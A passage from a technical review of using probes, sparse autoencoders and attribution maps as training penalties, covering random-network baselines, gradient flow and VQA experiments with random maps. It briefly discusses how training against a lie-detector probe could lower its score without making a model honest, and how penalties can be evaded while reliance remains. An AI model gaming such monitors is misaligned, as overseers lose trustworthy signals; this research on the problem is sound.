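The best-aligned features moved the probe's score more than three times as far as the features that ranked high on both lists, but changed only half as many answers. A feature can align closely with a probe and still matter little if it is rarely active. This is a risk when the score is used as a training signal, because a model could lower it considerably through features that have little effect on its answers.

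The paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion than the results support. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. The group chosen by alignment and activity did nearly as well, and that choice relied on information from the probe. The attempt to identify the important features from the probe's weights alone failed. The comparison is also less clear on new data. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the features high on both lists changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that only the probe ranked high.

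Changing the answers also didn't make the model honest. In a run with 800 statements, removing the features high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Part of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but the removal still changed 12% of the "True" answers and only 4% of the "False" ones. The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. A causal test can therefore show that a direction influences the answer without showing that it controls honesty.

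Tiwari and colleagues also fitted a logistic-regression probe with different amounts of regularization, which keeps the weights small. Its training accuracy was at least 98% every time, but the features it relied on changed. At the strongest setting, its 30 most important features had almost no overlap with those of the unregularized probe (7% of the combined list appeared in both). Accuracy on labelled examples therefore doesn't determine a probe's direction, and a training loss built on one of these probes would push the model in a different direction from a loss built on another.

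A causal test can also miss a direction that the model uses. Suppose two neurons, $A$ and $B$, are both active whenever a certain fact is true, and the model answers "yes" if either is active. Switching off $A$ doesn't change the answer, because $B$ is still active. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this example to show why removal alone can't identify a mechanism. Switching $A$ on when the fact is false changes the answer, so researchers should add the direction as well as remove it. Adding a direction can also mislead, if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

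### Learned features in random networks

Random networks can produce convincing SAE features, even though SAEs seem to avoid one weakness of probes because they are trained without concept labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models.

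They scored the features with automated interpretability, a common way to judge thousands of features at once. One language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "words about time". A language model then uses the description to judge whether marked words in new passages activate the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped. The scores differed more for the smallest models.

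As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and scores fell to about chance. The method can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it also gives high scores to structure that comes straight from the text.

Text has this structure because any particular word or topic appears only occasionally. If an input is a combination of a few active features, $x = Dz$, then a random layer gives $Rx = (RD)z$. The directions change, but the same few features are active, and an SAE can find them. In toy experiments, a small random network with ReLUs also seemed to make its input sparser, which would make the SAE's task easier. Heap and colleagues don't claim to know whether preserving the input's sparsity or increasing it matters more in large models.

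What did separate the two kinds of model was how many different tokens activated a feature. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy

$$-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and about 2.08 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract ideas. In randomized models it stayed lower, because most features responded to one or a few particular tokens. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, however, since the control with noise had high entropy at every layer.

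### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE. In one baseline, the directions $d_i$ were fixed at random values, so training could adjust only the encoder, which decides when each feature is active. In another, the encoder's weights were fixed at random values. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the directions started at random values and could change during training, but their cosine similarity to those starting values had to stay at or above 0.8.

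The table shows results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, then tests how accurately that feature identifies the concept. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing swaps feature values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

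| Sparse autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They cite baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability. But the sparse probing and causal editing scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline came that close on both. Across the models and layers they tested, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30.

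The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its features can turn partway toward meaningful directions. Let $r$ be a feature's random starting direction and $u$ a meaningful direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction $0.8r + 0.6u$ satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the closest of the SAE's 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 with $u$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given direction, but 0.6 could be enough to do well on these measures.

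Their other experiment gives clearer evidence. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has a feature for a rare behaviour, such as deliberate sabotage.

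### Which measures separate trained from random models

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, compared the trained Pythia-1B with the same model before any training. Probes on the raw activations were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the untrained one. Training the model clearly helped, cutting the probes' errors from 16 to 6 per 100 examples, but most of their accuracy did not depend on it.

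This seems to contradict the BERT result, where no layer stood out from the random copies, but the experiments differ. Karvonen and colleagues used a different model, 4,000 training examples per task and 35 tasks, including identifying languages and professions. They also compared the model with only one untrained version, so their result doesn't show how much accuracy varies between random networks.

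| Measure | Model | Does it separate trained from random? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for sentiment | BERT | Not significantly at any layer |
| Probe for location | Pythia-160m | Yes, in the final layers |
| Probes on 35 tasks | Pythia-1B | Yes, 94% against 84% |
| Automated interpretability, Heap and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | Hardly |
| Automated interpretability, Karvonen and colleagues | Pythia-1B | Slightly |
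| Sparse probing of SAE features | Pythia-1B | Yes |
| Removing a misleading clue through SAE features | Pythia-1B | Yes |
| Effect of removing SAE features on separate probes | Pythia-1B | Yes, but the random model scores higher |
| Entropy over tokens | Pythia models | Yes, in later layers |

Automated interpretability does badly because a feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and random networks have many such features. Karvonen and colleagues asked the judge which passages would activate a feature, while Heap and colleagues asked which words had been marked correctly. This may explain part of the small difference between their results. Sparse probing is harder to pass because one feature has to capture a concept, such as a profession, that many different words can indicate.

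The random model scored higher than the trained one on the measure of whether removing the SAE features tied to one concept worsens only the probe for that concept. Karvonen and colleagues caution against using this measure to compare different models, because the probes on the random model were much less accurate to begin with. A measure can therefore distinguish trained models from random ones and still give the random ones higher scores.

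Korznikov and colleagues' results are consistent with this. All their SAEs were applied to activations from a trained language model, so even the random directions could capture information the model had learned. A small gap between a trained and a frozen SAE shows that training the SAE added little on that measure, but the gap between a trained and a random language model can still be large.

An average over thousands of features is of limited use to a developer who wants to penalize or reward a single SAE feature. In the basic SAE, a feature's activity is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)$, which is a linear probe's score with negative values set to zero. The developer can therefore test the feature as a probe, by checking it on new data and changing it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. To compare the feature with random networks, the developer should train a new SAE on each random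 copy and pick that SAE's best feature with the same labelled examples, because the best of tens of thousands of features will often match a concept fairly well by chance.

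## What training changes when the tool ignores the decision

Putting an interpretability tool into a loss adds a second term to what training tries to lower:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R\big(E(x;\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $E(x;\theta)$ is the tool's output for input $x$, and $R$ turns that output into one number, such as the sum of the squared scores on a photograph's background. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use this form for penalties on both probes and attributions. For the weights $\theta_l$ of one layer, the chain rule gives

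$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_l} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_l} + \lambda \left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta_l}\right)^{T} \nabla R(E)$$

The factor $\partial E/\partial\theta_l$ measures how much the tool's output changes when that layer's weights change. If it is zero, the added term is zero however large $\lambda$ is, and the layer learns only from the task loss.

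The score of any frozen probe depends only on the model's weights up to the layer the probe reads, so a penalty on the score sends no gradient to the layers above. In the invented lie-detector example, the penalty therefore doesn't train the later layers that produce the lie to stop producing it.

### What the tool's output depends on

An edge detector's output depends only on the photograph, so every $\partial E/\partial\theta_l$ is zero, the penalty is constant, and training gives the same model with or without it. Gradient times input has a milder version of this problem, because a penalty on its squared scores has less effect on dark pixels. At the same slope, a pixel with brightness 0.1 contributes a hundredth as much to the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights as one with brightness 1.

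The same edge detector does have an effect as a reward or a data filter. In reinforcement learning, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y$. The reward $r$ need not depend on the weights, because training changes which answers the model writes. Suppose a lie detector responds only to wording and gives a hedged answer 1 point and a blunt one 0. If the model hedges with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the gradient is $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 at $p = 0.5$. Training makes hedging more common, whether or not the hedged answers are true. A filter that discards photographs with many edges in the background would similarly leave a classifier with birds against plain skies, whatever the classifier relies on.

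The reward route reaches every layer that influences the text, including those above a probe. Fel and colleagues separate this effect from a second one, which changes the score of a text the model has already written. The second effect appears only if gradients also flow through the score.

In a deep network, guided backpropagation depends almost entirely on the early layers. Suppose an early filter detects branches with strength $b$ and a later weight $v$ scales its contribution to the class score, so the classifier's reliance on branches is $vb$. If the tool measures only $b$, the penalty is $b^2$, whose gradient is $2b$ with respect to $b$ and 0 with respect to $v$. Starting from $b = v = 1$, training can shrink $b$ to 0.1 while the task loss raises $v$ to 10. The penalty then falls from 1 to 0.01, but the reliance is still 1.

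Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it discourages this escape. A very strong penalty could push $b$ to zero, which would end the reliance but also take branches away from any class that legitimately needs them.

A fully converged positive-only relevance rule gives the map $(\gamma^T u)\,c$, in which only $u$ comes from the upper layers. Scaling the map to length 1 gives

$$\frac{(\gamma^T u)\,c}{\lVert (\gamma^T u)\,c \rVert} = \mathrm{sign}(\gamma^T u)\, \frac{c}{\lVert c \rVert}$$

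The upper layers now control only the sign of the scores, which is constant except where it flips, so they get no gradient from the penalty. If the penalty squares the scores, the sign has no effect on it.

Real networks converge only approximately, which leaves a small gradient. The earlier example used the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). If each map is scaled so that its two scores add up to 1, moving all the relevance from one class to the other changes the first pixel's score by 1/3 after one layer, 1/27 after three and about 0.00002 after ten. The upper layers' influence on the penalty shrinks at the same rate.

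Noise causes a different problem, because the noise in a gradient map changes with the weights. Suppose that for one image the score on the background is

$$E(\theta) = \theta + 0.1 \sin(100\,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the true reliance and the sine is the noise. The noise never exceeds 0.1, so the map looks accurate. Its derivative, however, is $1 + 10\cos(100\,\theta)$, which swings between −9 and 11. When the reliance is larger than 0.1, a small step along the penalty's gradient goes the wrong way for about 47% of the values of $\theta$.

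Averaging helps if the noise in different images is unrelated. In this example, the random part of the push is as large as the useful part with about 50 images per step, and a tenth as large with 5,000.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) similarly argues that a penalty on unstable input gradients optimizes a poor signal. Its method instead penalizes the largest gradient that can result from small changes to the pixels the developer has marked as irrelevant. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for complex models, so the method approximates it.

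### A penalty that creates the reliance

A tool can also give the decision layers a gradient that points the wrong way. The following network is an invented illustration:

$$f(x) = x_1 + v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad v = (2, -2)$$

Let $x_1$ be legitimate evidence and $x_2$ a shortcut, such as the brightness of a hospital tag. For $x_2 > 0$, both hidden units equal $x_2$, so the true slope on $x_2$ is $v_1 + v_2 = 0$ and the tag does not affect the output.

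Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal and gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v_2) = 2$. A developer who trusts the map penalizes its square. The gradient of this penalty is initially 4 with respect to $v_1$ and 0 with respect to $v_2$. With no task loss and a learning rate of 0.1, training lowers $v_1$ from 2 to 1.6, then to 1.28, and eventually almost to 0, while $v_2$ stays at −2. The map's value is then almost 0, but the true slope has gone from 0 to almost −2, so the penalty has created the reliance it was meant to remove.

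A penalty on the true gradient, $(v_1 + v_2)^2$, behaves correctly here. The penalty's gradient with respect to each weight is $2(v_1 + v_2)$, so it leaves the original network unchanged and repairs the damaged one by raising both weights until they reach (1, −1).

| Output weights | True slope | Guided map | Guided penalty | True-gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 0 | 2 | lowers $v_1$ | no change |
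| (0, −2) | −2 | 0 | no change | raises both |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | lowers $v_1$ | no change |

Adding the task loss back prevents the damage if the training data contain tags unrelated to the label. The task loss then pushes the true slope back towards 0, and the weights settle at (0, 0). But a developer usually adds such a penalty because the tag and the label always occur together in the data, and then the task loss doesn't distinguish harmful uses of the tag from harmless ones.

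### Gates and biases

True gradients have a blind spot of their own in ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_k$, adds a bias $b_k$ (a constant for each neuron) and applies ReLU. If the final logit weights the last layer's activations by $w$, its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x S = W_1^T D_1 W_2^T D_2 \cdots W_n^T D_n\, w$$

Each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix of gates, with 1 for every active ReLU and 0 for every inactive one. The biases affect the product only by helping to decide which gates are open. Differentiation treats each gate as a constant, because it stays at 0 or 1 until it switches. Etmann (2019) proves in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* that a penalty on logit gradients in a ReLU network sends exactly zero gradient to every bias. The weights get a gradient, but it leaves out their effect on the gates.

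Suppose a network adds $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + b)$ to its score, with $b = -1$. For an image with $x_2 = 0.9$, the gate is closed, so the map is zero and the penalty changes nothing, even though raising $x_2$ to 1.5 would raise the score by 5. For an image that already has $x_2 = 1.5$, the slope is 10, and lowering $b$ to −1.5 would close the gate and bring the slope to zero. But the penalty has no gradient with respect to $b$, because the slope stays at 10 until the gate closes. The penalty can therefore only shrink the weight of 10, and only the task loss moves $b$.

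*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) shows that a ReLU network's output equals the input gradient times the input, plus a separate contribution from each bias that the gradient leaves out. At $x_2 = 1.5$, the input part is 15 and the bias part is −10, which add up to the actual score of 5.

Training can also reduce a penalty on logit gradients without changing the classifier's decisions. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the gradients arbitrarily without changing the probabilities. For example, if two classes have logits $3x_2$ and $x_2$, subtracting $3x_2$ from both gives 0 and $-2x_2$. The first class's gradient map is now zero, but the classifier makes the same decisions. Penalizing the gradient of the difference between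 the logits prevents this, though the biases still get no training signal.

Penalties on probabilities avoid the loophole and do reach the biases, but not in a useful way. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), an early proposal for training on input gradients, adds up the log probabilities of all classes and penalizes the squared gradient of the sum in regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. For two classes, with $d$ the difference between the logits and $p$ the probability of one class, the penalty on pixel $i$ works out to

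$$(1-2p)^2 \left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

The biases affect $p$, so they get a gradient, but it only pushes $p$ towards ½, which makes the classifier less confident. The gates still count as constants.

Penalizing the gradient of the ordinary loss has a different flaw, which is that the penalty shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer. For two classes, the penalty is the squared slope of $d$ multiplied by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. If the classifier is 99% sure of the right answer and $d$ has a slope of 5 on the shortcut, the penalty is only 0.0025. Fel and colleagues show that, with a linear readout and squared error, such a penalty is zero whenever the model fits the data exactly, even if it uses only the shortcut. They also attribute this flaw to *Right for the Right Reasons*, but that paper's formula sums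 over all classes and gives a penalty of about 24 in the same example.

### Smooth activations as a remedy

A smooth activation function replaces the switch with a gradual change. The softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Its gate is $\sigma(\beta z)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. The derivative of the gate with respect to the bias is

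$$\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big)$$

At $z = 0.5$, the second derivative of softplus is 0.24 for $\beta = 1$, 0.07 for $\beta = 10$, and practically zero for $\beta = 100$. A softplus that closely approximates ReLU therefore brings back the problem. For ReLU itself, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the second derivative as an infinitely narrow spike at zero, which training almost never hits.

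In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) tried to alter an image until its attribution map matched a chosen picture. ReLU's vanishing second derivative hindered the optimization, so they replaced ReLU with softplus during the search. They were adjusting pixels, but adjusting weights to change a map also requires the map's derivative.

The clearest evidence about the cause comes from *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024), which tested a related penalty on the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the weights. Training with this penalty also requires differentiating twice. Without it, ResNet-50 networks reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet with either ReLU or GELU, a smooth alternative. A moderate penalty improved the GELU network and harmed the ReLU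 one.

They then changed only the second derivative that the software used, leaving each network's outputs and first derivatives as they were. Giving ReLU an artificial second derivative brought its performance close to GELU's. Setting GELU's second derivative to zero made it perform about as badly as ReLU had. The failure therefore came from the missing second derivative rather than from another difference between the two functions.

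Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tried to make classifiers resist tiny malicious changes to an image by penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole input. For comparison, they used adversarial training, which trains a network on such altered images. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on normal images before the slash and on attacked images after it.

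| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% / 6.8% | 59.5% / 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% / 30.0% | 59.3% / 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% / 30.6% | 60.6% / 33.4% |

Adversarial training could make the ReLU network robust, but the network couldn't learn from the gradient penalty at the same strength. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed a low initial learning rate and an optimizer that adapts its step sizes even when they used smooth activations. In a larger network, the penalty made each training step take about two and a half times as long as in ordinary training.

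Replacing ReLU with GELU or SiLU in a trained ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy to 0%, and the network then needed three epochs of fine-tuning. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces ReLU with softplus to compute attributions, but without retraining. This probably works because softplus with a large $\beta$ stays much closer to ReLU than GELU or SiLU does.

A developer could also keep ReLU in the model and compute the penalty on a softplus copy with the same weights. The map would then describe the copy, which is a reason to keep the two functions close. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes smoothing as trading faithfulness for simpler maps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues, however, found that smoothing made maps better at predicting how the output responds to small input changes.

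Many newer models don't need the replacement. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures, and its vision transformers use GELU or SiLU. The gate problem therefore mainly affects older convolutional networks. Smoothing doesn't fix guided backpropagation, though, because the tool itself discards negative signals.

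Penalizing a finite change in the input also avoids the problem. One of the penalties that Fel and colleagues compare replaces a concept's value in the activations with the value from another example and squares the resulting change in the score. In the network with $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + b)$, replacing 0.9 with 1.5 changes the score by 5. The derivative of the squared change with respect to $b$ is 2 × 5 × 10 = 100, so training now lowers $b$ even though the activation is still ReLU. Dauphin and colleagues saw something similar with sharpness-aware minimization, which takes a finite step in the weights instead of differentiating twice. It worked with both ReLU and GELU.

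### Measuring where the gradient goes

A developer can measure most of these faults before training, on the model that training will start from. Let $g = \nabla_\theta R$ be the penalty's gradient over a batch of examples and $g_l$ its part for layer $l$. The share of each layer is

$$s_l = \frac{\lVert g_l \rVert^2}{\sum_m \lVert g_m \rVert^2}$$

A small step $-\eta g$ lowers the penalty by about $\eta \lVert g \rVert^2$, and $s_l$ is the part of that decrease that comes from layer $l$. For an optimizer that rescales the gradient, such as Adam, the developer should replace $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ with the dot product of $g_l$ and the layer's actual step. Biases are worth listing separately.

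If $g$ is zero everywhere, the tool's output depends only on the input or has already reached its target. If the decision layers' share of $g$ is close to zero, the penalty will act almost entirely on the earlier layers. To detect noise, the developer can compute $g$ on several separate batches and compare the directions. If the directions are nearly unrelated, each training step will be mostly random.

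A penalty can do harm even when the decision layers receive a substantial share of its squared gradient. In the network with $v = (2, -2)$, if we also train the weights from $x_2$ to the two hidden units, both equal to 1, the guided penalty's gradient is 4 for $v_1$, 8 for the weight into the first hidden unit and 0 for the other two weights. The output layer's share is 16/80, or 20%, but the penalty still does harm.

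The developer therefore also needs to take a small step and measure the reliance by intervention. For a classifier that may use the background, one measure is

$$C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(S_c(x_{\text{swap}};\theta) - S_c(x;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $x_{\text{swap}}$ is the same object on a different background. The step should lower $C$. In the small network, a step with $\eta = 0.01$ lowers the guided penalty from 4 to 3.25, an apparent success. But raising $x_2$ by 1, which had no effect on the score before the step, now lowers it by 0.20.

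Research on training one network for several tasks uses a similar measurement. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) takes a gradient step for one task and compares another task's loss before and after. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) uses the alignment between one task's update and the other task's gradient instead of measuring the loss again after the step. These scores vary widely between steps, so it averages them over many steps. The same approximation works here because a small step changes $C$ by about $-\eta\, g \cdot \nabla C$.

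A drop in $C$ can still be misleading, because shrinking every logit by 10% lowers $C$ by 19% without changing the relative importance of the background and the object. The developer should also swap the objects while keeping the backgrounds, and check that the effect of the background falls relative to that of the object. A random step of the same length gives a baseline for how much $C$ changes by chance.

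A single step also doesn't show how the task loss will respond. In the branch filter example, a penalty step that lowers $b$ from 1 to 0.9 also lowers the reliance to 0.9, so the tool passes. The model escapes the penalty only later, when the task loss raises $v$. To catch this, the developer can briefly train two copies, one with the penalty and one without, and compare their reliance after both have reached the same task loss.

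All of this requires some examples in which the developer can change the suspected cause and nothing else. If such pairs of original and changed examples exist for the whole training set, putting $C$ itself into the loss is simpler than using an attribution map. The map is more useful when the developer has only enough pairs for testing.

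## Image and text models trained on attribution maps

Since 2017, researchers have put attribution maps into the loss to stop models from using shortcuts, or to make them use the same parts of an image that people use. The models often did better on test data where the shortcut no longer worked. These gains may not have come from the maps, because an extra loss term can also help by disturbing what the model had already learned. In the best-studied case, random maps raised the scores as much as human ones.

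The experiments from 2017 to 2023 are now dated. They used small classifiers and early question-answering networks, but some had controls that are still worth copying.

### Penalties on known shortcuts

*Right for the Right Reasons* introduced Decoy MNIST, in which every digit has a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the square's brightness is $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so every 3 comes with a square of brightness 180. In the test images, the brightness is random. Without a penalty, a small multilayer perceptron classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. Penalizing the input gradient inside the square raised test accuracy to about 96%, the network's level on ordinary MNIST.

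The paper notes that penalizing gradients everywhere can improve generalization on its own, as a 1992 study found. Another of its experiments suggests that the location of the penalty matters. It used tiny images in which two rules always agreed, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but penalizing the corners made them learn the other one. Penalizing the top-row pixels reduced how many training examples the network needed, while penalizing the corners made learning harder when examples were few. A penalty that only smoothed the network should have had much the same effect in both places.

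In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, which runs forward through the network and splits each logit into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen group of features and a remainder $\gamma$. The loss penalizes the distance between $\beta$, after a softmax, and a target the developer sets. Computing the map needs no backward pass, so training doesn't have to differentiate twice.

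Rieger and colleagues' most realistic test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images contained a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones did. They froze the early layers of a VGG-16 network and trained only the fully connected ones, so the penalty acted only on the layers that make the decision. On test images without patches, the penalty raised AUROC from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the patched images out of the training set gave 0.88, so using the attribution map added little over simple filtering. The gradient penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* lowered AUROC to 0.75, but the comparison is unfair because memory limits had forced a smaller batch and a low learning rate.

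The gains were larger for text. Rieger and colleagues planted shortcut words in film reviews to indicate the label, then trained an LSTM network to classify the reviews as positive or negative. When the shortcut words were "he" and "she", the penalty raised accuracy on unbiased reviews from 64.2% to 78.0%. With "the" and "a", accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.2%.

Another of their experiments shows how a higher score can mislead. They gave each MNIST digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test set. An ordinary network got 0.2% of the test images right, and a penalty on contextual decomposition raised this to 31.0%. A penalty on expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients, raised it to 10.0%, but only by making the network give the same answer to every image, which is right a tenth of the time with ten digits. The ordinary network scored far below that because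 the test set reversed the shortcut it had learned, so a penalty could raise accuracy fiftyfold while leaving the network unable to tell digits apart.

### Training models to look where people look

Visual question answering has the same kind of problem. A model receives a photograph and a question, such as "What sport is this?", and can often guess the answer without looking at the photograph, because the answer to about 40% of such questions in the training data is "tennis". The VQA-CP data set penalizes guessing by using different answer frequencies in the training and test sets. In VQA v2, the standard version, the frequencies match.

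Two methods from 2019 were meant to make models rely on the image. Both started from UpDn, a network that detects objects in the image and combines their features with the question. They measured an object's importance by summing the gradients of an answer's score with respect to the object's features.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used maps from an experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer the question. Their method, HINT, looks for pairs of objects that the network and the people rank in opposite orders:

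$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(r',\,r)\ \text{misordered}} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

Here $\alpha_r$ is the network's importance score for object $r$. If people ranked a skateboard above a tree, but the network gives the skateboard 0.2 and the tree 0.5, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. With human maps for only 6% of the data, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP and from 62.9% to 63.4% on VQA v2.

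Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, added a penalty for wrong answers. If the network calls a bathroom a bedroom, the loss reduces the influence of an important object, such as the sink, on "bedroom" relative to its influence on "bathroom". The quality of the maps seemed to matter surprisingly little. Accuracy on VQA-CP reached 49.5% when they took the important objects from people's written explanations, and 48.5% when they used the objects named in the question and answer, although these included only a little over half of the objects from the explanations.

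### The same gains from random maps

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* by retraining both methods with three kinds of wrong map. The first inverted the human scores, so that the least relevant objects counted most. The second gave each object a fixed random score, and the third drew new random scores every epoch. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, in percent.

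| Maps used in training | HINT, VQA-CP | Self-critical, VQA-CP | HINT, VQA v2 | Self-critical, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP, the maps made almost no difference to accuracy. The versions trained on human and random maps were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions, and statistical tests found no significant difference between them.

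Shrestha and colleagues explain the gain as regularization, in which the extra loss kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely. Training accuracy on VQA-CP fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. The networks partly lost information about which answers were common in training, which helped on VQA-CP, where answer frequencies differ between training and test, and hurt on VQA v2, where they don't. The small gain that Selvaraju and colleagues reported on VQA v2 came from a run that also used the questions without human maps.

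If this explanation is right, maps shouldn't be necessary. Shrestha and colleagues therefore added a loss that trained the network to give every answer a score of zero, right or wrong. This loss pushes down each answer's logit in proportion to its current score, so the highest-scoring answers fall fastest. With the loss applied to only 1% of the training data, the network reached 48.9% on VQA-CP.

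The results by question type are less clear-cut than the totals. With self-critical training, human maps gave 48.0% and random maps 45.1% on questions that need neither a number nor a yes or no. Random maps did better on yes-or-no questions, with 74.7% against 70.3%, and the two differences nearly cancelled out in the totals. But the network without maps already scored 47.2% on the first group, so human maps improved on it by only 0.8 points.

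The human maps did change what the gradients highlighted, although the improvement in answers did not depend on them. The rank correlation between HINT's importance scores and people's rose from 0.01 to 0.10 with human maps, and to about 0.05 with random maps. But in 70% of HINT's correct answers, the most influential object was not among the three that people considered most relevant.

Reich and Schultz (2024) limit how far this finding extends in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*. They point out that the detected features often lack the object a question is about, in which case no map could direct the network to it. They found that visual grounding methods can help much more when the evaluation ensures that the relevant information is present.

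*VisFIS* (2022) found that training on human maps helped, and that the gains disappeared when random maps replaced them. On the computer-generated scenes of CLEVR-XAI, its method beat the best baseline without human maps by 1.1 points on familiar data and 4.7 points on data from a different distribution. It also gained about a point on new data with a larger model, LXMERT. But most older methods didn't beat a baseline without human maps, which agrees with what Shrestha and colleagues had found.

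### Better maps without better generalization

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks with better attribution maps also generalize better. They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognize an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in the test set 90% came from the other. In a second task, pneumonia was correlated with the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and the test set again reversed the correlation.

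One study compared several ways of making a network ignore everything outside a marked region. GradMask penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to pixels outside the region. Another method shuffles those pixels during training and uses no attribution map. A third, ActDiff, gives the network both the normal and the shuffled image and penalizes differences between the activations they produce.

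In the table, the first number is AUROC on the test set. The second is the overlap between the strongest input gradients and the marked region, where 1 is a perfect match. Both are averages over ten runs.

| Training method | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
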